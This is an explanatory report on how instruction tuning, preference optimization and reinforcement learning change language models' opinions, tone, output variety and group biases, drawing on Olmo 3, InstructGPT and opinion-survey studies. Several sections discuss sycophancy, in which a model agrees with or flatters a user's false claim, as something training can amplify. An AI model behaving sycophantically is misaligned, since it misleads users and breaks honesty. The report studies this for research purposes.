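# How instruction tuning, fine-tuning and alignment training change the opinions, tone and group biases of language models

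## From text predictor to assistant: the stages of training and what they can change

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict text, mostly from the web, which produces a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, give answers that people like and follow rules. This later stage, called post-training, turns the base model into the chat model that people use, often under a name ending in "Instruct". Instruction tuning, fine-tuning and alignment training are looser names for parts of post-training.

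Post-training makes a model more useful. It can also change the opinions the model states, the tone and variety of its writing, and what it says about people and groups. Researchers disagree about which stage causes these changes, partly because developers can use very different data for the same stage.

The usual order of stages goes back to InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it from the base model GPT-3 in three steps. First, contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. Next, they ranked answers the model had produced, and a second model learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the first model to produce answers that the second one scored highly.

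Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, keeps roughly this order but hands most of the contractors' work to other language models. It is a good recipe to follow because Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, released the data for every stage along with checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model at different points in its training. The direct-answer version, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through these steps:

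| Stage | Amount of data | Who or what wrote it | What training rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.93 trillion tokens | Authors of web pages (76%), academic documents (14%), code and other sources | Predicting the next token |
| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens | Language models for more than half, web and academic authors and programmers for the rest | Predicting the next token |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2,152,112 prompts | Chatbot users and dataset builders (prompts), often other chat models (answers) | Reproducing the example answer |
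| Preference optimization | 259,922 prompts | Stronger and weaker language models | Making the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one |
| Reinforcement learning | 171,950 prompts | The model itself, during training | Passing a check, or a high grade from another model |

### Pretraining

Pretraining rewards only prediction, and nobody marks opinions as right or wrong. The model receives the beginning of a passage, and training adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that came next in the passage more probable.

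Developers choose the text a model learns from. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues kept only English web pages, sorted them into 24 topics, gave science and software a much larger share than they have on the web, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. The program that scored pages for quality was trained partly on WildChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, so pages that read a bit like a chatbot's answers probably had a better chance of being kept.

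Midtraining makes the distinction between base and chat models even less clear. It is a shorter round of the same next-token prediction on selected text, and in Olmo 3 about 6% of that text consists of instructions with answers. Some of these examples come from the fine-tuning data of Tülu 3, the institute's earlier open recipe. Comparing Olmo 3's base model with its chat model therefore misses any effect the examples already had on the base model. Tülu 3 uses the same post-training stages but has a different limitation, because it starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) points out that the pretraining text of that model is not public.

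### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also trains the model by prediction, now on prompts paired with example answers. It is called instruction tuning when the prompts are instructions. The model becomes more likely to produce answers like the examples, and this applies to everything in them, including the facts, the bullet points, the polite opening and the side they take or decline to take.

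InstructGPT's examples came from a team of about 40 contractors and covered some 13,000 prompts. Olmo 3 Instruct's examples cover over two million prompts, and other chat models wrote many of the answers. Ettinger and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1.

This makes it harder to attribute a trait to one stage of training. OpenAI had already post-trained GPT-4.1, so the model's answers carry the effects of that training. An opinion or turn of phrase that first appears in Olmo 3 at SFT may have come from OpenAI's preference data.

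The table also simplifies the starting point. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct began from a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, which had already gone through SFT on long written-out reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues did this because it raised the average benchmark score from 44.5 to 47.8 in a trial run.

### Preference optimization

SFT trains the model on one good answer per prompt. Preference optimization uses two answers per prompt and trains the model to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

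The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A reward model learned from these rankings to score any answer. The chat model then wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the model close to its SFT version, to stop it from producing odd text that happened to score well.

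A reward model gives each answer a single score, which doesn't show how much raters disagreed. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their method fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their contractors and themselves. They also recruited raters who had produced none of the training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters did. This is decent evidence about general quality but weaker evidence about contested topics, because the new raters came through the same vendors and the prompts only occasionally touched on controversial subjects.

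Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains a language model directly on preference pairs. It uses a simple loss (the measure of error that training reduces) and needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) likens the procedure to ordinary supervised learning. Who or what supplies the preferences probably still matters a good deal for the model's opinions and tone.

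Olmo 3's preference data no longer relies on people to choose the better answer. In many pairs nobody compares the answers. The preferred answer is whatever Qwen3 32B wrote, and the rejected one is whatever the far smaller Qwen3 0.6B wrote, both models from the Chinese company Alibaba. For other pairs, a GPT model grades a set of answers. The developers deliberately included answers from weak models in the set and used the worst answer as the rejected one.

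Ettinger and colleagues argue that a model learns more from the contrast between the two answers than from the quality of either. They tested this on the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Further SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers lowered the model's average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO, which paired the same answers with the weak ones, raised it from 70.3 to 72.9.

If the same holds for opinions, the effect of training on them should depend on the value gap, which is how much the preferred and rejected answers differ in the side they take rather than in style. When both Qwen models take the same position on a topic, training on the pair should do little to shift the chat model's position. When the larger model hedges and the smaller one picks a side, training favors hedging, even if nobody intended it to.

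### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes answers and a program rewards the ones that pass a check. A mathematical result has to match the reference, code has to pass its tests, and a reply has to follow the format specified in the prompt. These checks don't assess the opinions in an answer.

Olmo 3's last stage is only partly of this kind. Almost 50,000 of its prompts, 29% of the total, are general chat. Another language model, by default Qwen3 32B, sets the reward for these by grading each answer from 0 to 1. Only some of the prompts come with a reference answer for comparison. One source of the chat prompts is a newer release of WildChat, which Ettinger and colleagues describe as including political debates. So even this stage can reward a model's political answers according to another model's grades.

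### Values by choice and by accident

"Value alignment" is a common name for much of this, and it covers both the values developers put in on purpose and those that get in unintentionally. A company may write down principles for its model, set rules about what it should refuse, or train it toward a particular character. Olmo 3's developers also made deliberate choices. About 110,000 of the SFT prompts, or 5%, come from three safety datasets. The developers removed answers that mention other AI developers and filtered out examples whose written-out reasoning reflected "Chinese political values". That was a sensible worry, since Chinese models had produced much of the reasoning. Their published list of filters doesn't mention any other country's political values.

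Other effects of training are unplanned. GPT judges tend to prefer longer answers, and larger models tend to write them. In a fifth of Olmo 3's GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one before correction. A model trained on such pairs becomes wordy. Ettinger and colleagues noticed this and limited the difference to 100 tokens in the chat data.

A political lean in the same data would be harder to spot than length, which anyone can count. The benchmarks used in choosing checkpoints cover mathematics, reasoning, coding, knowledge, chat quality, tool use and safety, and have no category for political opinion.

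### Stance, tone and two kinds of group skew

Stance is whether an answer to a contested question supports a position, opposes it or stays neutral. Tone and style are how the answer is written, including whether it is warm or dry, hedged or blunt, long or short, and in paragraphs or bullet points. Stance and tone are easy to confuse. An answer that opens with sympathy for the user and then lists arguments on both sides has a warm tone and a neutral stance, but a reader who shares the user's view may well remember it as agreement.

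Writers also use "demographic bias" in two senses. The first is about whose opinions a model's answers resemble. If its survey answers look more like those of young graduates than those of retired churchgoers, it is biased in this sense, even if it never mentions either group. The second is about how a model treats or describes people. A model that rates the same CV lower under a different name is biased in this way, whatever its politics. Fixing one bias does not necessarily fix the other, because a model that perfectly matched the opinions of the whole population could, for that reason, repeat the population's prejudices about job applicants.

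InstructGPT is an early example of training that improved a model's tone without clearly reducing its group biases. When the prompt asked for respectful text, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. It did not significantly improve on Winogender and CrowS-Pairs, two collections of test sentences for stereotypes. The contractors who helped train it had passed a screening test meant to select people sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups, which may have helped reduce rude language but did not visibly help with stereotypes.

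### One prompt, before and after post-training

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same unfinished sentences, including "Abortion access in America should be". The base model continued with "a right, not a privilege" and then gave a statistic about counties without an abortion provider. The chat model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic, offered a neutral summary, and began a list of arguments.

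The base model has no settled politics to lose, so this example doesn't show a liberal model becoming neutral. Given "Medicare for All would", the same base model continued that it would be a disaster for the American people. It has learned from a vast number of authors who disagree, and it produces probabilities over the ways a text might continue. Its continuations of the abortion sentence include some that sound like campaign leaflets for abortion rights and some that sound like leaflets against them. A single completion is one sample from this distribution, and a small change in the prompt can shift the whole distribution. To describe a base model's opinion, a researcher has to sample many continuations or read off the probabilities, and then state which prompt they belong to.

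A chat model also works with probabilities, but its answers vary much less than a base model's. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Karouzos, Tan and Aletras drew 16 answers per prompt from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models on 15 tasks. By their measure, the base model gave the equivalent of about 3.4 answers with distinct meanings, and the finished chat models about 1.8. It therefore makes more sense to ask about a chat model's default behavior than about a base model's, where default behavior means what the model says when the prompt asks for no particular perspective. Some of the apparent change in opinion after post-training may just be this narrowing, as one of the many views the base model could express becomes the usual one.

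### Inherited, brought out, suppressed or created

When a chat model reliably shows a trait, such as a lean on gun control or a habit of flattering the user, it may have inherited that trait from the base model. Later training may instead have brought the trait out, turning something the base model does occasionally into the default. Training may also have created the trait, but this is hard to establish, because a base model that doesn't show a trait under a hundred prompts might still show it under the next one. When a chat model doesn't show a trait, training may have suppressed it, possibly without removing it. Tam argues that this happened to partisanship in Llama 3.1.

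The natural first test is to ask a base model and its own chat version the same questions. This can show that something changed between the two, but not which stage changed it, and guesses about the stage have often been wrong. For example, many papers attribute sycophancy, which is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or candor, to preference optimization. But Yang and colleagues tested checkpoints of three open models, Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and found that after SFT each already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after the preference stage.

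The stage responsible for most of a change can also differ between two versions of one model. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 Think lost 62% of the base model's variety of meaning at SFT and another 4% at DPO. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the losses were 38% and 23%. Both versions went through the same kinds of training in the same order, but on different data. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because Instruct started from Think's SFT checkpoint and had regained some variety before it was measured. Still, someone who studied only Think would attribute nearly all of the loss to SFT, even though a large share of Instruct's loss came at DPO. To find out whether the stage or its data causes a trait, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed.

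## What the training objectives predict

Every stage of training has an objective, a quantity that training increases or decreases. Suppose a model takes one side of a contested question half the time and the opposite side the other half. For each kind of training, we can use the objective to calculate the split the model would reach if training ran to completion. Training usually stops earlier, so these calculations predict the direction of a change better than its size.

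### Supervised fine-tuning copies the mix in its examples

SFT lowers the cross-entropy loss, the average of −log *q* over the example answers, where *q* is the probability the model gives to each answer. If 70% of the example answers to a question support a policy and 30% oppose it, the loss is lowest when the model supports the policy 70% of the time. If every example supports it, the loss is lowest when the model always does too. The model's earlier opinions don't affect either result, because the loss doesn't reward staying close to them.

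SFT therefore has no built-in tendency to narrow opinions. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, tested this by training four small chat models on people's answers to three large surveys, including the US General Social Survey. They measured variety by the chance that two answers to the same prompt match. Before this training, three of the four models typically gave matching answers 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the human respondents did. With enough examples, all four came close to the human rate. The measure captures how much answers vary but not which answer is most common, so a model that turned a 70/30 split into 30/70 would also score perfectly.

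SFT data for chat models rarely looks like a survey. Chat models wrote many of Olmo 3's example answers, and if those models nearly always decline to take sides, a model that copies them faithfully will too. SFT can narrow a model's opinions a great deal this way, but the narrowness comes from the examples rather than the training objective.

### Reward training multiplies the odds

Preference optimization usually turns comparisons into reward scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two answers' rewards. Raters split evenly when the rewards are equal, and about 62% prefer A when its reward is 0.5 higher.

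Training then raises the average reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, divided by a number called β. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution, which applies to each prompt separately:

new probability = starting probability × exp(β × reward) ÷ Z

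The starting probability is how likely the model was to give this answer before the stage began. The starting model is usually the SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, so the effects of SFT carry over. The reward is the answer's score, and exp(β × reward) is *e* raised to the power of β times that score. A larger β weakens the penalty and shifts more probability toward high-scoring answers. Dividing by Z, the sum of the top line over all possible answers, makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

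In this report, β is the inverse temperature, as in Dierking and colleagues' paper. Other papers often use β for the weight of the penalty, which is the inverse, so a *smaller* β in those papers means stronger training. A penalty weight of 0.1 there corresponds to a β of 10 here.

Z cancels out when comparing two stances. Training simply multiplies the odds between them by exp(β × reward gap). The table shows the result for a stance whose answers all score 0.5 higher than those of its rival:

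| Share of answers before training | β = 1 | β = 4 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 88% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 45% | 94% |
| 1% | 2% | 7% | 60% |

With no reward gap, none of these shares would change at any β. β and the gap affect the shares only through their product, and reward models score on different scales, so a β of 4 may produce a small shift in one experiment and a large one in another. DPO has the same optimum.

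### Small majorities become large ones

A gap of 0.5 corresponds to 62% of raters preferring one stance. If a model initially gives each stance equally often, training at β = 1 leaves it with the same 62/38 split as its raters. Training at β = 4 makes it give the majority's stance 88% of the time.

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case "preference collapse". In their example, 51% of raters prefer one of two answers. Without a penalty, the best policy is to give that answer every time. A weak penalty barely changes this. At β = 100, a model that starts by giving each answer half the time ends up giving the preferred one 98% of the time, even though the two answers' rewards differ by only about 0.04.

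A better reward model wouldn't fix this, because even if the rewards match the 51/49 split exactly, the optimum also depends on the starting probabilities and on the developers' choice of β. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that favors spreading probability over many answers, chosen so that the optimum reproduces the raters' split. When they trained Llama 2 7B this way, its divergence from the reward model's preferences was 1.57, compared with 2.23 with standard RLHF, so most of the mismatch remained.

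Penalties in practice can be very weak. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) describe a penalty weight of 0.001 as common, which is a β of 1,000 in the notation used here. A reward difference of 0.1 would then multiply the odds of the higher-reward answer over the other by more than 10<sup>43</sup>. They conclude that mode collapse, in which a model settles on one or a few answers, results from the objective itself and not from a failure of training.

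Their experiments show how far real training can fall short of this optimum. They trained Qwen3 1.7B on WildChat prompts against a reward model, using two standard algorithms. The average number of distinct answers went from 4.01 to 3.96 with one algorithm and 3.88 with the other, and both changes are within the margin of error. However, a measure of how much the answers varied in meaning fell from 0.220 to about 0.19.

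Researchers disagree somewhat about the remedy. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) proposes replacing the usual KL penalty with other measures of distance. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the direction of the KL divergence still allows collapse, and Xiao and colleagues argue that a broader family of such measures keeps the bias toward majorities. Changing the penalty may well help with variety, but it probably won't reliably preserve minority opinions.

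### Rare views are hard to install

Reward training multiplies the starting odds, so a rare stance needs a large advantage to become the default. With a reward gap of 0.5, a stance that starts at 10% becomes as likely as its rival at a β of about 4.4, while one that starts at 1% needs a β of about 9.2.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) derives a general version of this result. Under weak training, a stance's share changes by roughly β × gap × *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its starting share. Weak training therefore hardly changes a model that is already one-sided, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 for an even split but only about 0.01 when the model gives one stance 99% of the time.

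A small measured change at the preference stage is weak evidence that the preference data were balanced. If SFT has already made a model almost always neutral, preference data that lean strongly to one side may have little measurable effect, while the same data could have a large effect on a model that SFT had left evenly split.

Training can reverse a model's initial leaning, though this is hard. When raters are unanimous, the Bradley–Terry gap has no upper limit, so enough training can overcome any starting odds above zero. Dierking and colleagues trained models on unanimous preferences for one side of a cultural disagreement, and that side became the default even where the model had initially leaned the other way.

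### Style can move stance

If the preference data has no value gap, training should change style and leave stance alone, unless style and stance go together, as they often do. Training favors a stance when answers with that stance score higher on average among the answers the model writes. Suppose raters like long answers and don't care about politics. If the model's neutral answers tend to be longer than its partisan ones, the neutral answers will still score higher, and training will make the model more neutral.

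When training is strong, comparing the average reward of each stance can also give the wrong direction of change. Shapira and colleagues point out that a few answers with very high scores can outweigh all the others. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time and corrects it half the time. Every correction scores 0.5, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% are so charming that they score 3. Corrections have the higher average, and at β = 1 agreement falls to 42%. At β = 4, however, agreement rises to more than 99%, nearly all of it in the charming style.

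Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards can narrow a model's answers in practice, even though every passing answer gets the same score and the optimum keeps the relative odds of those answers. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B to print either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up printing a single number, mostly the 1 that the model had favored from the start.

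Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how training proceeds. In their analysis, the push an answer receives equals its current probability times its advantage, which is how far its reward is above the average. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 60% of the time, another correct answer 30% of the time and a wrong answer 10% of the time. Both correct answers have the same advantage, but the more common one gets twice the push, so its lead in probability grows.

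Sinha and colleagues overstate their result when they call collapse inevitable even when rewards are equal. In their own equation, the push toward collapse is zero when every answer earns the same reward, and it weakens as wrong answers disappear. Their derivation also omits a KL penalty. Still, a check that ignores opinions could strengthen whichever stance a model already gives most often, as long as some of the model's answers fail.

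### Pooled ratings hide disagreement

A reward model's single score also leaves out who the raters were and how much they cared. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this missing information "hidden context". Its example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly and hurts the students who need the money.

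For example, if 80% of users gain 1 point of benefit from seeing other content and 20% lose 10 points, users are worse off by 1.2 points on average. The comparisons still favor the other content by 80 to 20, because each user's vote counts equally no matter how much they care.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned rewards rank answers by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Suppose 45% of raters like a liberal answer best, 45% like a conservative answer best, and both groups put a neutral answer second. The other 10% like the neutral answer best and are split on the other two. The neutral answer gets the highest reward because it beats each partisan answer 55% of the time. If the model initially gives all three answers equally often, then after training at β = 10 it gives the neutral one about 79% of the time,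 even though 90% of raters put a partisan answer first.

Distributional preference learning, a proposed remedy, estimates a range of possible scores for each answer. A wide range can reveal that raters disagree or applied different criteria. In one dataset, some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether answers avoided harm. The method detected this conflict without data on which criterion each rater had used, but it does not determine whose preference should take priority.

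Some ratings may not reflect a real preference. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, removed the raters with the most inconsistent answers, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. If training amplifies small majorities, it matters whether those majorities are real, and on value-laden questions developers often don't know.

### Familiar text gets a bonus

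Raters' taste in writing also influences training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that people have a "typicality bias", a preference for text that is familiar and easy to process. They model the reward as an answer's true quality plus α times the log of its probability under the base model, where α measures how much raters like typical text.

To estimate α, they compared 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more probable answer tended to get a higher helpfulness rating, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which base model supplied the probabilities. The paired answers could still differ in clarity or organization, so some of the measured bias may be a reasonable preference for better writing.

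Putting this reward into the formula raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.57 and β = 1, two equally good answers that start at 70% and 30% would end at about 79% and 21%. With β = 4, they would end at about 94% and 6%. These figures are illustrative, because the estimate of α uses the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

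Typicality bias therefore weakens the prediction that stance will not change when the two answers in each pair agree. If one stance is more common in the pretraining text, raters may score answers that express it higher because they sound more familiar, even if the raters have no political preference. The effect on wording is probably larger, since many phrasings of the same opinion are about equally good and familiarity can decide which one raters prefer.

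### Bringing out old dispositions or installing new ones

The *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which Chunting Zhou and colleagues named in 2023, holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Later training mainly teaches it which style and format to use. Extending the hypothesis to opinions suggests that post-training selects among views the base model already expresses. The rival hypothesis is that post-training gives the model new dispositions.

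The formula for reward training can only reweight answers that already have some probability, which seems to favor selection, but a language model gives almost any sentence some probability. In the table, a stance goes from 1% to 60% at β = 10. Whether this counts as bringing out an old view or installing a new one depends partly on how those terms are defined.

The two hypotheses do make different predictions about experiments:

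| Experiment | If post-training mostly brings views out | If post-training installs views |
|---|---|---|
| Give different base models the same post-training | Their opinions stay different | Their opinions converge |
| Vary the amount of training data | A few examples are enough | More data keeps shifting opinions |
| Ask the chat model for a view it no longer volunteers | It can still express the view well | It may struggle to |

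None of these tests is decisive alone. A few examples could teach a model a simple new rule, and base models that learned from similar web pages might agree before any post-training. The answer may also differ between traits. For example, a political lean might come mostly from pretraining, and a habit of refusing to discuss elections mostly from later examples.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that the reward model keeps some of that model's leanings. They compared two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same preference data, using one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The one built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama scored "Freedom" highest.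 Pretraining can therefore influence a chat model through both its starting probabilities and the rewards used to train it, so a reward gap doesn't only reflect what raters wanted.

Evidence on whether views are lost is more mixed. *Verbalized Sampling* prompted chat models to give several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, this recovered about 67% of the base model's variety without further training, which suggests that post-training had suppressed much of that variety without erasing it. However, Dierking and colleagues found that one-sided training also made models worse at expressing the opposing view on request and at recognizing which answer fitted it. The formula can't predict this because it treats each prompt separately and doesn't account for how training on one prompt changes the answers to another.

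## Opinion questionnaires given to base and chat models

Researchers often study a model's opinions by giving it a survey written for people. Some compare its answers with those of human populations to find out whose opinions they resemble. Others give the same questions to a base model and the chat model made from it to find out what post-training changed. The best-known results come from models that are several generations old. The survey format probably causes some of the differences.

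### Matching answers to American opinion

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, built a test called OpinionQA from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization. It has 1,498 multiple-choice questions on topics from guns to personal relationships, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The researchers gave the questions to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs.

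In this test, the researchers show the model a question with lettered options and record the probability it gives each letter as the next token, instead of having it write an answer. They then drop the probability of the refusal option and rescale the rest to add up to 100%. They can compare the resulting distribution with poll results.

They compare two spreads of answers by numbering the options in order and measuring how far probability would have to move to turn one spread into the other. They divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1. For example, if everyone in a group answers "a great deal", the first of four options, a model that always answers "a fair amount", the second option, scores 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all", the last option, scores 0. A model's *representativeness* for a group is its average score over all the questions.

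The base models most resembled moderates, people on low incomes, and Protestants or Catholics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback were closer to people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like the base models. Here are the scores by political ideology for two of OpenAI's models:

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (human feedback) |
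|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 |

text-davinci-003, which was trained with feedback, matched every group less well than the base model did, including liberals. The drop was smallest for liberals, so their lead over conservatives grew from 0.001 to 0.038. The two models may also differ in ways other than the feedback training, since the developers published incomplete descriptions of how they made them.

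Text-davinci-003's excessive certainty likely contributed to the general decline. It typically gave a single option more than 99% of the probability. It did this for approval of Joe Biden, even though real Democrats disagree with one another. On contentious topics, its answers came close to the most common answers of liberals and moderates, but on religion they were closer to those of conservatives.

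A model can seem to resemble a different group just because training made it more certain. For example, one group might split 50/50 on a question with two options, while another splits 80/20. A model that gives each option half the probability scores 1.0 with the first group and 0.7 with the second. If training makes it always choose the second group's favorite, the scores become 0.5 and 0.8. The model now resembles the more united group, although it favored neither option before. This could explain some of the shift that Santurkar and colleagues measured, but it doesn't explain why the model's answers so strongly favored approving of Biden rather than disapproving.

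They also point out that the groups OpenAI's feedback-trained models resembled were similar to the contractors who trained InstructGPT, mostly young and college-educated people. Almost none of the contractors were 65 or older, and the models matched that age group's opinions poorly. This fits the idea that models pick up their raters' opinions, but the base models, which were trained without raters, also matched older people poorly. What older people write on the web, and how little, may matter as much as who the raters are.

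### Opinions from other countries

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) tested models on questions that other language models had written. It found that RLHF led models to repeat users' opinions back to them and to express stronger political views, which were often left-leaning, for example on gun rights.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the survey method to other countries. Its test, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions from two international surveys. The researchers gave it to an Anthropic model trained with RLHF and constitutional AI, a method that uses a written list of principles to guide training. The model's answers most resembled those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries.

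The differences on some questions are much larger than the average. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy.

The model's answers moved closer to those of Russians when it was asked how someone from Russia would answer, but not when it was asked the questions in Russian. The answers it gave as someone from Russia were partly stereotyped. On a question about sex between unmarried adults, it gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9%, while only about 31% of Russians chose that answer.

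Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and were surprised to find no strong effect on whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This is compatible with Perez and colleagues' results, because a model's answers can become more strongly opinionated without becoming more similar to those of another country's population.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, compared checkpoints from before and after post-training. They studied nine models built on Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, using 245 GlobalOpinionQA questions that people in seven countries had answered. Post-training moved every chat model closer to US opinion relative to opinion in China, Jordan and Nigeria, but made no clear difference relative to opinion in Brazil, Germany and Australia.

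A similar gap appeared in how well models understood different kinds of English. The models had to guess the secret word from transcripts of a word-guessing game. The SFT version of Mistral was more accurate than the base model by 29.3 points on transcripts of American speakers, 20.3 on those of Nigerian speakers and 15.2 on those of Indian speakers. Preference training added little. The gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1, although the starting figure is a little misleading because the base models guessed only 5% to 8% of the words, which left almost no room for a gap.

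### Newer models still give narrower answers

These early studies tested GPT-3-era models, Llama 2 and an early Claude. Their rankings of groups and countries are weak evidence about current chatbots, but newer open models show the same narrowing.

In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) tested matched base and chat versions of Qwen3 14B and two sizes of Olmo 3. They asked the models 59 Pew questions about the economy and let them answer in free text, as if in an interview. Another model then sorted each answer into one of the survey's options. This avoids models' known tendency to favor particular letters or positions when they answer multiple-choice questions by letter.

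About 25% to 27% of the base models' answers would have to change to match the spread of human answers, compared with 37% to 46% for the chat models. Giving every option equal probability would be off by 27%, so the base models did little or no better than that. On a measure that gives credit for near misses, the base models did clearly better than equal probabilities, while the chat models did about the same or worse.

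The researchers also asked the models to answer as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants. The differences between the groups' answers were about 70% as large as in reality for the base models and about twice as large for the chat models.

But when Grief-Albert and colleagues asked the models to predict the percentages directly, the chat models usually did better than the base models. For the larger Olmo 3, the average error fell from 0.460 to 0.347 after post-training. The chat model could describe the range of public opinion fairly well but didn't reproduce it in its own answers. Post-training seems to have narrowed the models' default behavior without removing what they had learned about people who disagree. The prompts for base and chat models weren't identical, which may account for some of the difference.

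### Seven matched pairs on international disputes

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, argue that post-training rather than pretraining gives models a preference for some countries over others. They tested matched pairs of base and chat models from seven developers, three Western and four Chinese. They gave the models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and had them choose which country had acted more justifiably. The test covered 28 pairs of countries in English, French and Chinese.

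The researchers swapped the order of the countries and averaged the results. They also asked which country had acted *less* justifiably, because a model with a real preference should then pick the other country. Only 31 of the 79 scenarios passed this check consistently enough for the main analysis.

They report the results in log-odds, where 0 means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 in a country's favor, and +3 means about 20 to 1. These are the scores for China from the Chinese developers' models, with English prompts:

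| Model (developer) | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The models from Meta, Google and the French company Mistral all moved away from China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Bladon and Bent therefore count six of the seven models as moving toward their developer's home region, but for the Western models this only means moving away from China. They count Mistral's chat model among the six even though it disfavored France in English, with a score of −1.46.

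Six out of seven is also weak evidence of a general pattern. By the researchers' own test, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance 12.5% of the time. A second test, which accounts for the size of each change, gives 3.2%. Two of the six pairs are doubtful. GLM's base model behaved so unlike the others that it may have already been trained on instruction data, and Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of only 0.04%. Without these two pairs, the count is four out of five, and a count at least that high would occur by chance 19% of the time.

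Qwen 2.5 is the strongest case. Its preference for China persisted across three rewordings of the question. It also favored an invented country with a Chinese-sounding name, Zhaodong, over one with an English-sounding name, Bretherland. Instructing it to be as neutral as possible reduced its score from +3.09 to +1.37 but didn't remove the preference.

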